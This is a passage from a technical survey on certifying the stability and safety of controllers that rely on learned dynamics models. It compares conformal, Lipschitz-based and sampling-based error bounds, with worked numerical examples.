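where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and α = 5%, the rank is 95, so ε is the 95th smallest score and four scores lie above it.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It requires the new score and the N old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the sorted list, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability.

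Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, put a conformal bound into both the Lyapunov and the barrier condition. They score each run by its largest residual up to a fixed time T and use the quantile q of these scores as ε. Their Lyapunov condition requires V̇ ≤ −cV for a positive constant c. If the scores are exchangeable, V decays at least as fast as e^(−ct) up to time T with probability at least 1 − α. Under the barrier condition, the state stays in the safe set up to time T, also with probability at least 1 − α. These guarantees extend only to the horizon of the recorded runs, while an ordinary certificate covers all future time.

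A small failure probability α requires many runs. If N is less than (1 − α)/α, the rank k exceeds N and the bound is infinite. Hsu and Tsukamoto's condition therefore requires at least 19 runs for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%. The probability 1 − α is an average over possible calibration sets, the sets of recorded runs that determine q. For one fixed calibration set, the probability that a new score stays below the bound follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. In the example with 99 scores, this probability has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and it is below 90% for about one calibration set in 40. If ε is the largest score, so that k = N, the chance that this probability is at most 1 − p₀ is (1 − p₀)^N, as before.

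A learned V may slightly violate even the condition on the model, because training rarely satisfies an inequality exactly. Hsu and Tsukamoto handle this with a second calibration: they run the controller, record the largest violation in each run, and take a conformal quantile ρ of these values. V then stays below V(0)e^(−ct) + ρ(1 − e^(−ct))/c, so the proof no longer gives convergence to the equilibrium. The two failure probabilities add, so calibrating each at 5% gives an overall guarantee of 90%. For a barrier function, the corresponding lower limit on h may be negative, and safety is then no longer guaranteed.

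A single error bound for the whole region is looser than necessary where the model is accurate. Dividing the region into 100 cells and taking the maximum residual in each would give a bound that depends on the state, but 10,000 test points leave only about 100 per cell. With 99.9% confidence for all cells together, up to 11.5% of each cell could then have a residual above its measured maximum. Fitting a prediction σ(x) of the error size on separate data requires fewer test points. Each test point is then scored by ‖e‖/σ(x), and the bound is ε(x) = sσ(x), where s is the conformal quantile of the scores from all test points. A poor σ makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds with the stated probability.

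*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) derives error bounds from measured residuals for model predictive control. It trains a second model to output a covariance matrix for the dynamics model's error at each state and input, then calibrates that matrix with conformal prediction. The calibrated bound applies to the planned state and input, but disturbances can move the system away from the plan, so the method must also account for the error at other states in the tube around the planned trajectory.

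Researchers also use conformal prediction to estimate errors in the certificate. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) estimates the error of a learned barrier function h and subtracts it from h, which shrinks the safe set but leaves the gradient unchanged. This accounts for error in h rather than the error in the dynamics model that the margin ε‖∇h‖ covers.

### A new controller visits new states

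Exchangeability usually fails once the bound is used, because the bound changes the controller. The calibration runs come from an earlier controller, and their residuals determine ε, which enters the robust condition used to choose the new one. The new controller applies different inputs and visits different states, so its residuals may not resemble the earlier ones. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow different controllers in different runs but still assume that the scores are exchangeable.

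In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which this assumption turns a safe system into an unsafe one. The model is ẋ = u, the true system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. Calibration runs start uniformly between 0 and 1, last two units of time and use the constant input u = −0.3. This input makes x increase on the true system, so every run is safe. The residual has size 0.3(2 + x), which grows along each run, and its maximum stays below 0.3(1 + 1.9e^0.6), about 1.34, in 90% of runs.

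Now let ε = 1.34 in the robust barrier condition with γ(h) = 0.5h. The condition on the model becomes

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x,

so the controller applies an input of at least 0.84 from every starting state. On the model, this input moves the state away from the boundary. On the true system it moves the state toward the boundary, and every run leaves the safe set within one unit of time. The residual is at least 2.5 at the start of every run. A bound that was supposed to hold in 90% of runs holds in none.

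The model in this example has the wrong sign for the effect of the input, and the calibration residuals are at least twice the velocity it predicts. An engineer who looked at the data would probably reject the model. The example proves that the guarantee can fail completely, but it does not show how often this happens with a reasonably accurate model.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by updating the controller in small steps. Let r be the error bound in the current controller and q the conformal quantile from runs under that controller. Suppose that changing the bound to r′ can raise the largest residual of any run by at most κ|r′ − r|. The next bound must then satisfy

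r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With κ = 0.2, r = 1 and q = 0.7, the smallest solution is r′ = 0.75. The extra 0.05 above q covers the change of controller, so the new controller's guarantee holds before its first run. If κ is less than 1/3, the successive bounds settle near a fixed value, at a distance that depends on the sampling error in q.

The method needs fresh runs for every update. Its guarantee holds for the particular calibration set with confidence 1 − δ, rather than on average, which requires at least 231 runs per update for α = 10% and 99% confidence. The larger difficulty is κ, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive from Lipschitz constants of the model, the controller and the unknown true dynamics. It grows exponentially with the length of the run. They suggest estimating part of it from data, which lowers the confidence level. Either way, the guarantee depends on how the true system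 responds to a change of controller, while ordinary conformal prediction makes no assumption about the dynamics.

Weighted conformal prediction instead gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new situation. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* uses it to bound errors outside the training distribution. Hsu and Tsukamoto explain that the guaranteed probability falls by a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the distribution of the scores changes when the new score is swapped with a calibration score. These distances are generally unknown, so even an engineer who chooses sensible weights may not know how much of the guarantee remains.

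### Certificates that start from a given bound

Much of the work on robust certificates takes a worst-case bound as given and addresses how to find V, h and a controller for it. The most detailed recent example is by Wei and colleagues, whose condition covers every disturbance up to a known limit ε(x). They state that their framework does not certify an unknown model. If the disturbance represents model error, the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", and obtaining that bound is a separate problem.

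They train two neural networks together, one for V and one for the controller. Training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the controller that minimizes a quadratic cost for the linearized system. The loss penalizes sampled states where V is not positive or where the robust decrease condition fails outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Two more terms raise V on the region's boundary and make it more uniform there, so that a larger level set fits inside. Of the network pairs that satisfy the conditions at all samples, the algorithm keeps the one with the largest level set.

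The separate verification step covers the whole region by branch and bound. Write the condition as Φ(x) ≥ 0. For a box with midpoint x_m and half-widths v, the simplest lower bound on Φ is

Φ(x_m) − K‖v‖,

where K is a Lipschitz constant of Φ. If this is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and checks both halves. It stops with a failure if it finds a violation.

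This simple bound requires very small boxes. For a smooth Φ, Wei and colleagues also use the gradient at the midpoint, which gives

Φ(x_m) − |∇Φ(x_m)| · v − ½H‖v‖²,

where |∇Φ| takes the absolute value of each component and H limits the second derivative. The unknown remainder now shrinks by a factor of four when the box's width halves. In the worst case with n states, making the tolerance 100 times smaller multiplies the number of boxes by 100ⁿ with the simple bound and by 10ⁿ with the gradient. For six states, these factors are a trillion and a million. The decrease condition itself is not smooth, because it contains a norm and the controller's output has limits, so it needs a specially derived version of the bound.

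The derivative limits come from the design of the networks, in which no layer can increase distances. This fixes the Lipschitz constant of the whole network before training and gives formulas that bound its second and third derivatives. For V the restriction is minor in principle, since multiplying V by a positive constant changes neither its level sets nor the sign of V̇.

The table gives results for V with one hidden layer of 128 units. Verification times are averages over four training runs, measured on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. The certified share is the fraction of the chosen state region inside the verified level set.

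| System | States | Disturbance limit | Time to verify decrease | Certified share | Certified share with LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.4 N·m | 0.7 s | 71.9% | 23.3% |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 0.1 rad/s | 1.9 s | 62.1% | 50.6% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 s | 39.8% | 0.12% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.02 N | 13 s | 5.4% | 0.19% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.003 m/s² | 8.4 min | not given | not given |
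| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 0.025 N | 9.5 h | not given | not given |

An earlier neural method certified 28.6%, 44.1% and 2.6% of the regions for the first three systems, and its training did not converge in reasonable time on systems with four or more states. The existing verifier dReal finished checking the pendulum's decrease condition within an hour in two of four trials, taking about 989 seconds when it did. It did not finish the quadrotor in six hours.

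The certified share falls partly because an ellipsoid fills less of a box as the dimension grows. The largest ellipsoid that fits fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 52% in three and 31% in four. The pendulum's level set comes close to the limit for its dimension, but the cart-pole's is far below it. A larger network with three hidden layers raised the cart-pole's share only from 5.36% to 5.43%, and verification took six times as long.

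The disturbances in the larger examples are also very small. The quadrotor's limit of 0.003 m/s² is about 0.03% of gravitational acceleration, and it applies only to horizontal motion. A model learned from flight data would rarely be that accurate, so the results show fast verification more than tolerance of realistic model error. All six examples use known equations with a prescribed disturbance, so none tests the estimation of ε from data.

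The verifier's tolerance matters for the same reason. The algorithm returns success when its lower bound on Φ is non-negative, or when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ differ by at most 10⁻⁶. In the second case, a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ may remain. This is more than the decrease required near the excluded ball for the cart-pole, the quadrotor and the arm, so only a non-negative lower bound proves strict decrease there.

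When the disturbance represents model error, the controller can increase the error bound. Wei and colleagues consider a residual that vanishes at the equilibrium and has Lipschitz constants K_x in the state and K_u in the input. If the controller has Lipschitz constant γ_π, the error bound is ε(x) = (K_x + K_uγ_π)‖x‖. The cart-pole controller's Lipschitz constant is limited to γ_π = 84, so even a K_u of 0.01 adds 0.84‖x‖ to the bound.

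### Barrier functions from demonstrations, and uncertain parameters

Robey and colleagues also take the bound as given, but they learn a barrier function h from demonstrations of safe behavior. Their optimization requires h to be positive at the demonstrated states, to be negative on a surrounding layer, and to satisfy the robust flow and jump conditions at the data points. Extra slack at those points extends the conditions to nearby states if the data are dense enough. In practice, they drop the constraints on Lipschitz constants during training and check them afterward.

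Robey and colleagues tested the method on a simulated compass gait walker, training with a disturbance limit of 0.25 and testing with limits from 0 to 0.4. The walker took more steps on average with the robust barrier function than with an ordinary one. However, the ordinary barrier function was itself much more robust than the controller that supplied the demonstrations. They attribute this to the slack at the data points. The error bound therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over that controller.

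Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the approach to a car that estimates its state from camera images. They assume one error bound for the dynamics and another for the state estimate, and test the controller in the driving simulator CARLA.

A bound on the residual vector doesn't use any knowledge of where the error comes from. Often the equations are reliable and only a few parameters, such as masses or friction coefficients, are uncertain. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) requires the barrier condition to hold for every parameter vector θ in a given set. This is difficult to enforce directly because θ can multiply the input u, so the controller would have to minimize over θ inside its optimization over u.

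Linear programming duality removes the inner problem. Suppose that at the safety boundary ḣ = −1 + θu, where θ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the controller must keep ḣ ≥ 0. For a fixed u, the smallest value of θu is the solution of a linear program in θ. By duality, it equals the largest value of

0.8λ₂ − 1.2λ₁ subject to λ₂ − λ₁ = u and λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0.

Any λ₁ and λ₂ that satisfy these constraints give a valid lower limit on θu. The controller can therefore choose u, λ₁ and λ₂ together, subject to 0.8λ₂ − 1.2λ₁ ≥ 1. All constraints are linear, so the problem remains a quadratic program. The smallest safe input is u = 1.25, the input needed when θ = 0.8.

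When each parameter has its own interval, the controller could instead impose the barrier condition at every corner of the parameter set. Ten parameters would give 1,024 corners, while duality adds only 20 variables. The engineer can also check a parameter set more easily than a general residual bound, for example by weighing the heaviest permitted payload. But the guarantee assumes the equations have the right form. Unmodeled flexibility in an arm, for instance, may not correspond to any value of its masses.

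### When the true equations are known

Engineers sometimes train a network f̂ to approximate accurate equations f that are too slow for real-time control, such as a detailed simulation. Both f and f̂ are then available as code, so finding the worst-case residual, the largest ‖f − f̂‖ over a region, is an optimization problem that requires no sampling.

The hip-mass experiment of Robey and colleagues comes close to this. They knew the walker's equations but let the hip mass vary between 9.25 and 10.75, used a mass of 10 in the model, and set the error bound to 0.1. They note that maximizing the difference between the two sets of equations over the mass interval could give a more accurate bound.

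A rigorous calculation encloses the values of f − f̂ over entire boxes of states, since maximizing over a grid would again leave gaps. One method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval that contains it. The resulting bounds are always valid, unlike a test-set maximum, but they can be loose. Suppose f(x) = sin x on the interval from 0 to 1, with the polynomial x − x³/6 in place of the network. The largest residual is 0.0081, at x = 1. Interval arithmetic on the whole interval gives a bound of 1.01, because it treats each occurrence of x as independent. Dividing the interval into 100 equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.018, and smaller pieces bring it closer to the true value.

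The same kind of calculation works for neural networks. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) pass sets of states through a neural barrier function, layer by layer, to obtain a set that contains all its possible outputs. They represent these sets as zonotopes, which are projections of high-dimensional cubes and record how different quantities vary together. They also enclose the gradient of the barrier function and the known vector field, so a training loss of zero proves the certificate. They don't learn the dynamics, but the same enclosures could bound the difference between a network and the equations it approximates.

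A bound computed this way is a true worst case relative to the equations. The difference between the equations and the physical system needs a separate bound, which must be added to ε.

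## Error bounds from Lipschitz constants

A finite test set leaves the model's error between the test points unknown. If the true dynamics and the model both have known Lipschitz constants, the error cannot rise much over a short distance. The largest measured error plus an allowance for the distance to the nearest test point then bounds the error at every state, with no failure probability. However, the engineer has to know a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics in advance and usually needs very many samples.

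### From the samples to every state

Zhou and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for a neural network model. Let K_f and K_φ be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics f and the network f̂, and let α be the largest residual at the known samples. The covering radius δ, which is unrelated to the failure probability δ in the discussion of test sets, is the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample. If the system has a control input, a point z consists of the state and the input.

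Take any point z and its nearest sample z_i. The residual at z splits into three differences:

f(z) − f̂(z) = [f(z) − f(z_i)] + [f(z_i) − f̂(z_i)] + [f̂(z_i) − f̂(z)].

The first is the change in the true dynamics over a distance of at most δ, so its size is at most K_f δ. The second is a measured residual and is at most α. The third is the change in the network over the same distance, at most K_φ δ. By the triangle inequality,

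‖e(z)‖ ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ,

and the right-hand side serves as the error bound ε.

More samples reduce δ, and better training reduces α. Zhou and colleagues point out that the samples used to compute α need not be the training data. One can train the network on a smaller set, then compute α and δ from a much larger set spread uniformly over the states and inputs. This saves training time but not measurements, because each sample still requires the true derivative at that point. The derivation treats the measured derivatives as exact, so a bound on their noise has to be added to α, just as it is to a test-set maximum.

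The bound is conservative because it uses separate Lipschitz constants for f and f̂. It allows for the true dynamics rising and the network's output falling all the way from the sample to z. In a good model, f̂ mostly follows f, so the two changes largely cancel, but the bound does not account for this.

### Training V to fit the error bound

The robust margin is again ‖∇V‖ε, so Zhou and colleagues require V to decrease on the model at a rate of at least β, where β exceeds this margin.

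Their algorithm first fits the dynamics, then trains the controller together with a second network for V, which has only six hidden neurons in every experiment. The loss penalizes sampled states where V is not positive or does not decrease, and it also penalizes ‖∇V‖. With β fixed, the gradient penalty favors a V that is no steeper than needed for the required decrease. Multiplying V by one half would not help, since it halves the rate of decrease as well as the gradient.

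Training checks only sampled states, so a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks the rest of the region. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula about real numbers has a solution. Here a solution is a state that violates the condition, either because V ≤ 0 or because V̇, computed from the learned model, is above −β. Like the verifier of Wei and colleagues, the solver dReal works through boxes of states. If it rules out a violation in every box, the condition holds throughout the region. Otherwise it returns a possible counterexample, which the algorithm adds to the training set before training continues. Zhou and colleagues set dReal's precision to 0.01, so it may return a state that only comes close to violating the condition. This can cause unnecessary retraining, but it doesn't weaken a successful check.

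The check must leave out a small ball around the origin, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium and cannot be below −β nearby. The ball's radius was 0.2 for the oscillator in the table below and 0.1 for the unicycle. If the model is exact at the equilibrium, the same constants give a proportional error bound, ‖e‖ ≤ (K_f + K_φ)‖x‖, for a closed loop without further input error. This bound could in principle extend the check to the inside of the ball, but with the pendulum's constants it is tighter than the constant bound only within about 0.00006 of the origin.

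Zhou and colleagues close the gap by assuming that an LQR controller stabilizes the linearization ẋ = Ax + Bu of the true system at the origin. They also assume that the region of attraction given by the controller's quadratic Lyapunov function contains the unchecked ball and a level set of V around that ball. They use the neural V to prove that the state enters the level set, and the quadratic function to prove that it then converges to the origin. Without these assumptions, they can still prove that the state enters the level set and remains in it.

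This assumption requires more knowledge than a Lipschitz constant, since computing an LQR controller requires A and B. The quadratic function is also derived for the LQR controller, so an engineer who keeps the neural controller running near the origin would have to check that it stabilizes the linearization too.

The table applies the bound to the three examples from Zhou and colleagues. The Van der Pol oscillator has no control input, the unicycle follows a path, and the pendulum must balance upright.

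| Example | K_f | K_φ | δ | α | Error bound | Largest ‖∇V‖ | Margin | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 3.460 | 5.197 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 | 0.0128 | 1.249 | 0.0160 | 0.02 |
| Unicycle | below 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.0223 | 4.43 | 0.0988 | 0.1 |
| Pendulum | 33.214 | 633.806 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.0384 | 0.51 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

In all three cases the margin is below β, so the certificates hold if the listed constants are right. The certified regions were larger than those from a classical LQR analysis, though this comparison is less informative for the unicycle because the LQR estimate was restricted to angles below 20 degrees, where the linearization is reasonable. For the oscillator, the region was comparable to one that the same neural method found with the true equations.

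The pendulum passes narrowly, since increasing the covering radius from 0.00005 to 0.0000513 would raise the margin to β. Its error bound is the sum of 0.0017 from the plant's Lipschitz constant, 0.005 from the measured residuals and 0.0317 from the network's Lipschitz constant, which contributes 83% of the total.

### How many samples the covering radius requires

Zhou and colleagues verify the pendulum on a disc of radius 4 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Each sample covers at most a disc of radius δ = 0.00005, so the ratio of the areas shows that at least (4/0.00005)² = 6.4 billion samples are needed. Recording them at 100 measurements per second would take two years.

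Even 6.4 billion samples would be enough only if they lay along the closed loop, with each state paired with the input that the final controller applies there. These pairs form a surface above the disc. The surface is larger than the disc below it where the controller changes steeply, so 6.4 billion is a lower limit. Covering every input between −20 and 20 makes the region three-dimensional, and comparing volumes gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ samples, which would take a simulator about 120 years to produce at a million per second.

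The paper gives no sample count for the pendulum, but it reports that the Van der Pol model was trained on 9 million points from a square with sides of length 3. A grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points would have this many samples and a spacing of 0.001, twice the stated δ. However, the points farthest from the grid points are the centers of the cells, at a distance of 0.00071. Using this distance as δ raises the margin from 0.0160 to 0.0183, which is still below β.

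If the 9 million points were random instead, 46% of locations would have no sample within 0.0005. The covering radius would be about 0.0024 and the margin about 0.037, so the check would fail. Even a regular grid might not be enough for the pendulum. If its δ is also half the spacing of a grid over states and inputs, the true covering radius is √3δ and the margin is 0.032.

A covering radius this small also requires very precise measurements. For the pendulum's angle, 0.00005 radians is about half a step of a 16-bit encoder. These numbers are feasible for a simulated system with two states, but hardly for a physical one.

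### Bounding the network's Lipschitz constant

The pendulum network's Lipschitz constant of 633.8 is 19 times the plant's. A network can fit the plant closely and still have a much larger constant, because training compares values, not slopes. For example, a residual of 0.005 sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.005, but its slope reaches 5. Part of the gap may also arise because the method for computing K_φ gives an upper bound, not the exact constant.

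For a network with one hidden layer,

f̂(x) = W₁ρ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁,

where W₀ and W₁ are weight matrices, b₀ and b₁ are constant vectors, and ρ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. For common activation functions such as tanh, the slope of ρ lies between 0 and 1. The hidden layer therefore cannot increase distances, and the product of the matrix norms, ‖W₁‖‖W₀‖, is a valid Lipschitz constant. It is often far too large because it assumes that the directions W₀ stretches most are also the ones W₁ stretches most.

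Zhou and colleagues use LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed to obtain tighter bounds. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. The input to hidden neuron i changes by Δv_i, the i-th component of W₀Δx, and its output changes by Δz_i. Since the slope of ρ is between 0 and 1, the output change has the same sign as the input change and is no larger, so

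Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for non-negative weights t_i and the smallest L² such that, for every Δx and Δz,

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δz‖² ≥ 2 Σ t_i Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i).

The right-hand side is non-negative for any changes the network can produce, so the left-hand side is too, and the output change W₁Δz has norm at most L‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δz, so the inequality is a condition on a matrix that depends linearly on L² and the weights. A semidefinite program, a convex problem with such matrix conditions, finds the best values of L² and the weights.

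The network f̂(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x − 4) forms a bump between 0 and 4. The product of its weight norms is √2 · √2 = 2, while LipSDP gives a bound of 1. The true constant is 0.999 because the two neurons are never steep at the same input. LipSDP's bounds can be further from the constant of the function being learned. *ExLipBaB* (2026) reports an experiment in which they averaged 1.62 and 1.30 for two kinds of network fitted to the absolute value function, whose constant is 1.

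The networks of Zhou and colleagues have 100 to 200 hidden neurons in one layer, so the program is small. In deeper networks, the matrix grows with every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the total computation grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the bounds from ECLipsE, the earlier version of this method, as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), algorithms that compute the Lipschitz constant exactly take exponential time.

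Xu and Sivaranjani's other improvement is more useful for a learned dynamics model. LipSDP bounds the slope over all possible inputs, while a certificate covers only a limited region. Their method starts from a ball of inputs and works layer by layer. It bounds the range of values that reaches each neuron, then replaces the slope limits of 0 and 1 with the smallest and largest slopes in that range. For the bump on the interval from 1.5 to 2.5, both neurons have slopes between 0.027 and 0.181. The program then gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.154, the exact value on this interval, instead of 1.

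Xu and Sivaranjani's general rule correctly takes the largest slope over a neuron's whole range, but their explicit formula for tanh gives too small a value when that range includes zero. It uses the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero, which is less than the true maximum of 1. A certificate built on this formula could therefore use a constant that is too small.

In their experiments, the bound approached the norm of the network's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives, as the input region shrank. An engineer could cover the pendulum's region with small balls, bound the slope on each and use the largest result as K_φ. If this gave 33, as for the plant, the certificate would allow a covering radius of about 0.0005, ten times the original value. The minimum number of samples along the closed loop would fall from 6.4 billion to about 60 million, and the number over all inputs by a factor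 of about 1,100. But if the network really is steep somewhere in the region, a tighter calculation cannot bring K_φ below that slope. The network would have to be trained with a limit on its slope, as Wei and colleagues do for V and the controller.

### Constraints from every sample at once

A Lipschitz constant for the residual itself avoids counting the slopes of the plant and the model separately. Taylor and colleagues use such constants, L_f for the drift error and L_g for the input-effect error, to build their set of possible error pairs (A, b) at a state x. A sample at x_i with input u_i and measured model error F_i then requires

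‖b + Au_i − F_i‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g‖u_i‖)‖x − x_i‖ = ε_i(x).

Intersecting these constraints from all samples can give a much smaller set than using only the nearest sample. Suppose a scalar residual depends only on the state x, has Lipschitz constant 2, and was measured as 0.28 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = 0.1. At x = 0.05, the first sample allows values from 0.18 to 0.38 and the second allows values from 0.02 to 0.22, so the residual must lie between 0.18 and 0.22. Adding the allowance for distance to the largest measured residual would only bound its magnitude by 0.38. The smaller interval also shows that the residual is positive, so the controller can compensate for 0.2 and keep a margin for the remaining 0.02.

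With m inputs, the set is bounded if the data include m + 1 samples whose vectors (u_i, 1) are linearly independent. These samples may come from different states, whereas separating the two errors exactly requires samples from the same state. However, the set can be very large at states far from the samples.

The dual program that covers the whole set gives each sample a vector of weights w_i and requires

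Σ w_i = ∇V and Σ w_i u_iᵀ = ∇V uᵀ.

These equations allow the unknown part of V̇ to be written in terms of the samples:

The expression ∇V · (b + Au) equals Σ w_i · (b + Au_i), which is the sum of Σ w_i · F_i and the remainder Σ w_i · (b + Au_i − F_i).

The first sum on the right contains only measured errors. The second is at most Σ ‖w_i‖ε_i(x), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the constraints on A and b. The controller therefore solves

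minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² over u and all w_i

subject to V̇ (model) + Σ w_i · F_i + Σ ‖w_i‖ε_i(x) ≤ −cV

and the two equations for w_i, where c is a positive constant. Any solution is safe for all pairs in the set. Duality adds that the best choice of w_i gives exactly the worst case, so the reformulation loses nothing. Because the constraint contains norms of the variables, this is a second-order cone program.

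Taylor and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated inverted pendulum. The model set both length and mass to 0.63 instead of their true value of 0.7, and it assumed that the input always has the same effect. In the true system, the input was weakest in the upright position, where the model overestimated its effect more than fivefold. The Lipschitz constants, computed from the true equations, were about 1.59 for the drift error and 1.88 for the input-effect error. Bounding the gravity terms of the plant and the model separately would give constants of 14.3 and 15.9, which add up to about 30, or 19 times the constant for the drift error.

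For the stability test, the data covered angles from 0 to 1 and angular velocities from −0.25 to 0.25 on a grid with spacing 1/40, which gives 861 states. One dataset paired each state with two inputs (−5 and −1), for 1,722 samples, and the other used six inputs between −5 and 5, for 5,166 samples. The pendulum started at an angle of 0.8. A controller that treated the model as exact failed to stabilize it. Both data-driven controllers stabilized it, as did a controller with the true equations, and the two data-driven controllers behaved almost identically.

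In the safety test, the state had to remain in a level set of V around the upright position, and the results followed the same pattern. This smaller region required only 231 grid states. Holding the true pendulum against gravity at angles up to 0.8 takes inputs between 0 and about −6, close to the range spanned by the two inputs in the smaller data set, which is probably why the four additional inputs made so little difference.

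An easier task partly explains why this example needs far fewer than billions of samples. The region has about one hundredth the area of Zhou and colleagues' disc, and V was given in advance and valid for the true system. But the main advantage comes from the small Lipschitz constants, which depend on a physical model with the right form. For a neural network model, the general upper bound on the residual's Lipschitz constant is again K_f + K_φ, or 667 in the earlier pendulum example.

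The computation also grows with the data. With 1,722 samples and two states, the program has 3,444 dual variables, and the simulated controller chose a new input 100 times per second. Taylor and colleagues note that higher-dimensional systems may require dividing the data into segments so that each program uses only some of the samples.

### Sampling the certificate inequality itself

The same argument can skip the model's error and go straight to the certificate. Fix V and a controller, and let Ψ(x) = V̇(x) + cV(x) on the true system, so that the certificate requires Ψ ≤ 0. Each sample of the derivative gives one value of Ψ, with no model involved. Let μ be the largest sampled value and L a Lipschitz constant of Ψ. Every state x has a sample x_i within δ, so

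Ψ(x) ≤ Ψ(x_i) + Lδ ≤ μ + Lδ.

If μ + Lδ ≤ 0, the condition holds at every state in the region. Samari and colleagues give this as a general theorem for inequalities that an optimizer enforces only at samples. They call the guarantee violation-free, unlike a scenario guarantee, which allows the condition to fail on a small part of the region. The engineer can check whether μ + Lδ ≤ 0 only after solving the sampled problem, because μ comes from the solution.

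Random samples can give a similar result with a stated confidence. As with test residuals, if 10,000 states are sampled independently and uniformly, Ψ exceeds μ on at most 0.069% of the region, with 99.9% confidence for a fixed V. If Ψ exceeded μ + Lr at some state, it would exceed μ at every state in the region within r of it. In a square with sides of length 2, those states cover more than 0.069% of the area once r exceeds 0.059, even around a corner. Therefore Ψ ≤ μ + 0.059L everywhere in the square, with the same confidence. A 100 by 100 grid uses the same number of samples but reduces the distance to 0.014, and its bound holds without a confidence level.

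The constant L depends on V as well as the plant. If M is the largest ‖∇V‖, H the Lipschitz constant of ∇V and S the largest speed ‖f‖ of the closed loop, then V̇ has Lipschitz constant at most MK_f + HS. This dependence becomes circular if V is not fixed in advance. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) describes the problem for a quadratic barrier function xᵀPx, where L depends on the size of P but the search for P requires L. An engineer can avoid this by limiting the size of P beforehand and computing L from that limit. The paper also describes using extreme value theory to estimate L from the steepest slopes between sampled pairs, which gives a statistical estimate instead of a proven upper bound.

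The number of samples grows quickly with the dimension, even for a very simple system. Let ẋ = −x in n dimensions and V = ‖x‖², with V̇ < 0 required wherever 0.1 ≤ ‖x‖ ≤ 1. In this region, V̇ = −2‖x‖² is at most −0.02 and has Lipschitz constant 4, so the covering radius must be below 0.005. Comparing volumes gives a minimum of about 200ⁿ samples, which is 40,000 for n = 2, 1.6 billion for n = 4 and 64 trillion for n = 6. Reducing the inner radius to 0.01 makes the minimum of |V̇| 100 times smaller and multiplies the number of samples by about 100ⁿ.

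Samari and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the dimension of the sampling space, which includes the inputs if the data must cover them. They add that grid sampling typically takes even more data than the scenario approach, and that the engineer must start the system at each chosen state. They therefore consider both approaches suited mainly to simulators.

Knowing the form of the equations can replace this dense coverage. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds on Zhou and colleagues' method but assumes that f(x, u) = AZ(x, u), where Z is a list of known functions and only the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum's acceleration, Z might contain the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. Three noise-free samples with linearly independent values of Z then determine the acceleration at every state, because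 only three coefficients are unknown. Z may also contain functions absent from the true dynamics, but each one adds a coefficient and requires at least one more sample.

Noisy data leave many matrices A possible, so Hu and colleagues train V and the controller to satisfy a robust condition for every possible A. Zhou and colleagues assumed stability in the ball around the origin, but Hu and colleagues prove it using a linearization and a semidefinite program. If the real pendulum has a form of friction that no function in Z can represent, however, the fitted equation is wrong and the proof does not apply to it, no matter how many samples the engineer collects.

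## Error bounds from Gaussian process regression

A Lipschitz constant limits only how steep a function is, so samples must be close together to constrain its values at the states between them. Gaussian process regression assumes stronger smoothness, encoded in a kernel, and combines all the measurements in each prediction. A few dozen measurements can then be enough for a useful error bound over a whole region. But the bound depends on the choice of kernel, and most versions also need a limit on how irregular the true function is.

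### The posterior mean and standard deviation

Let e(x) be one component of the residual, where x may include the control input, and let y_i be a noisy measurement of it at x_i. Before any data, the Gaussian process has mean zero and covariance k(x, x′). A common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ²),

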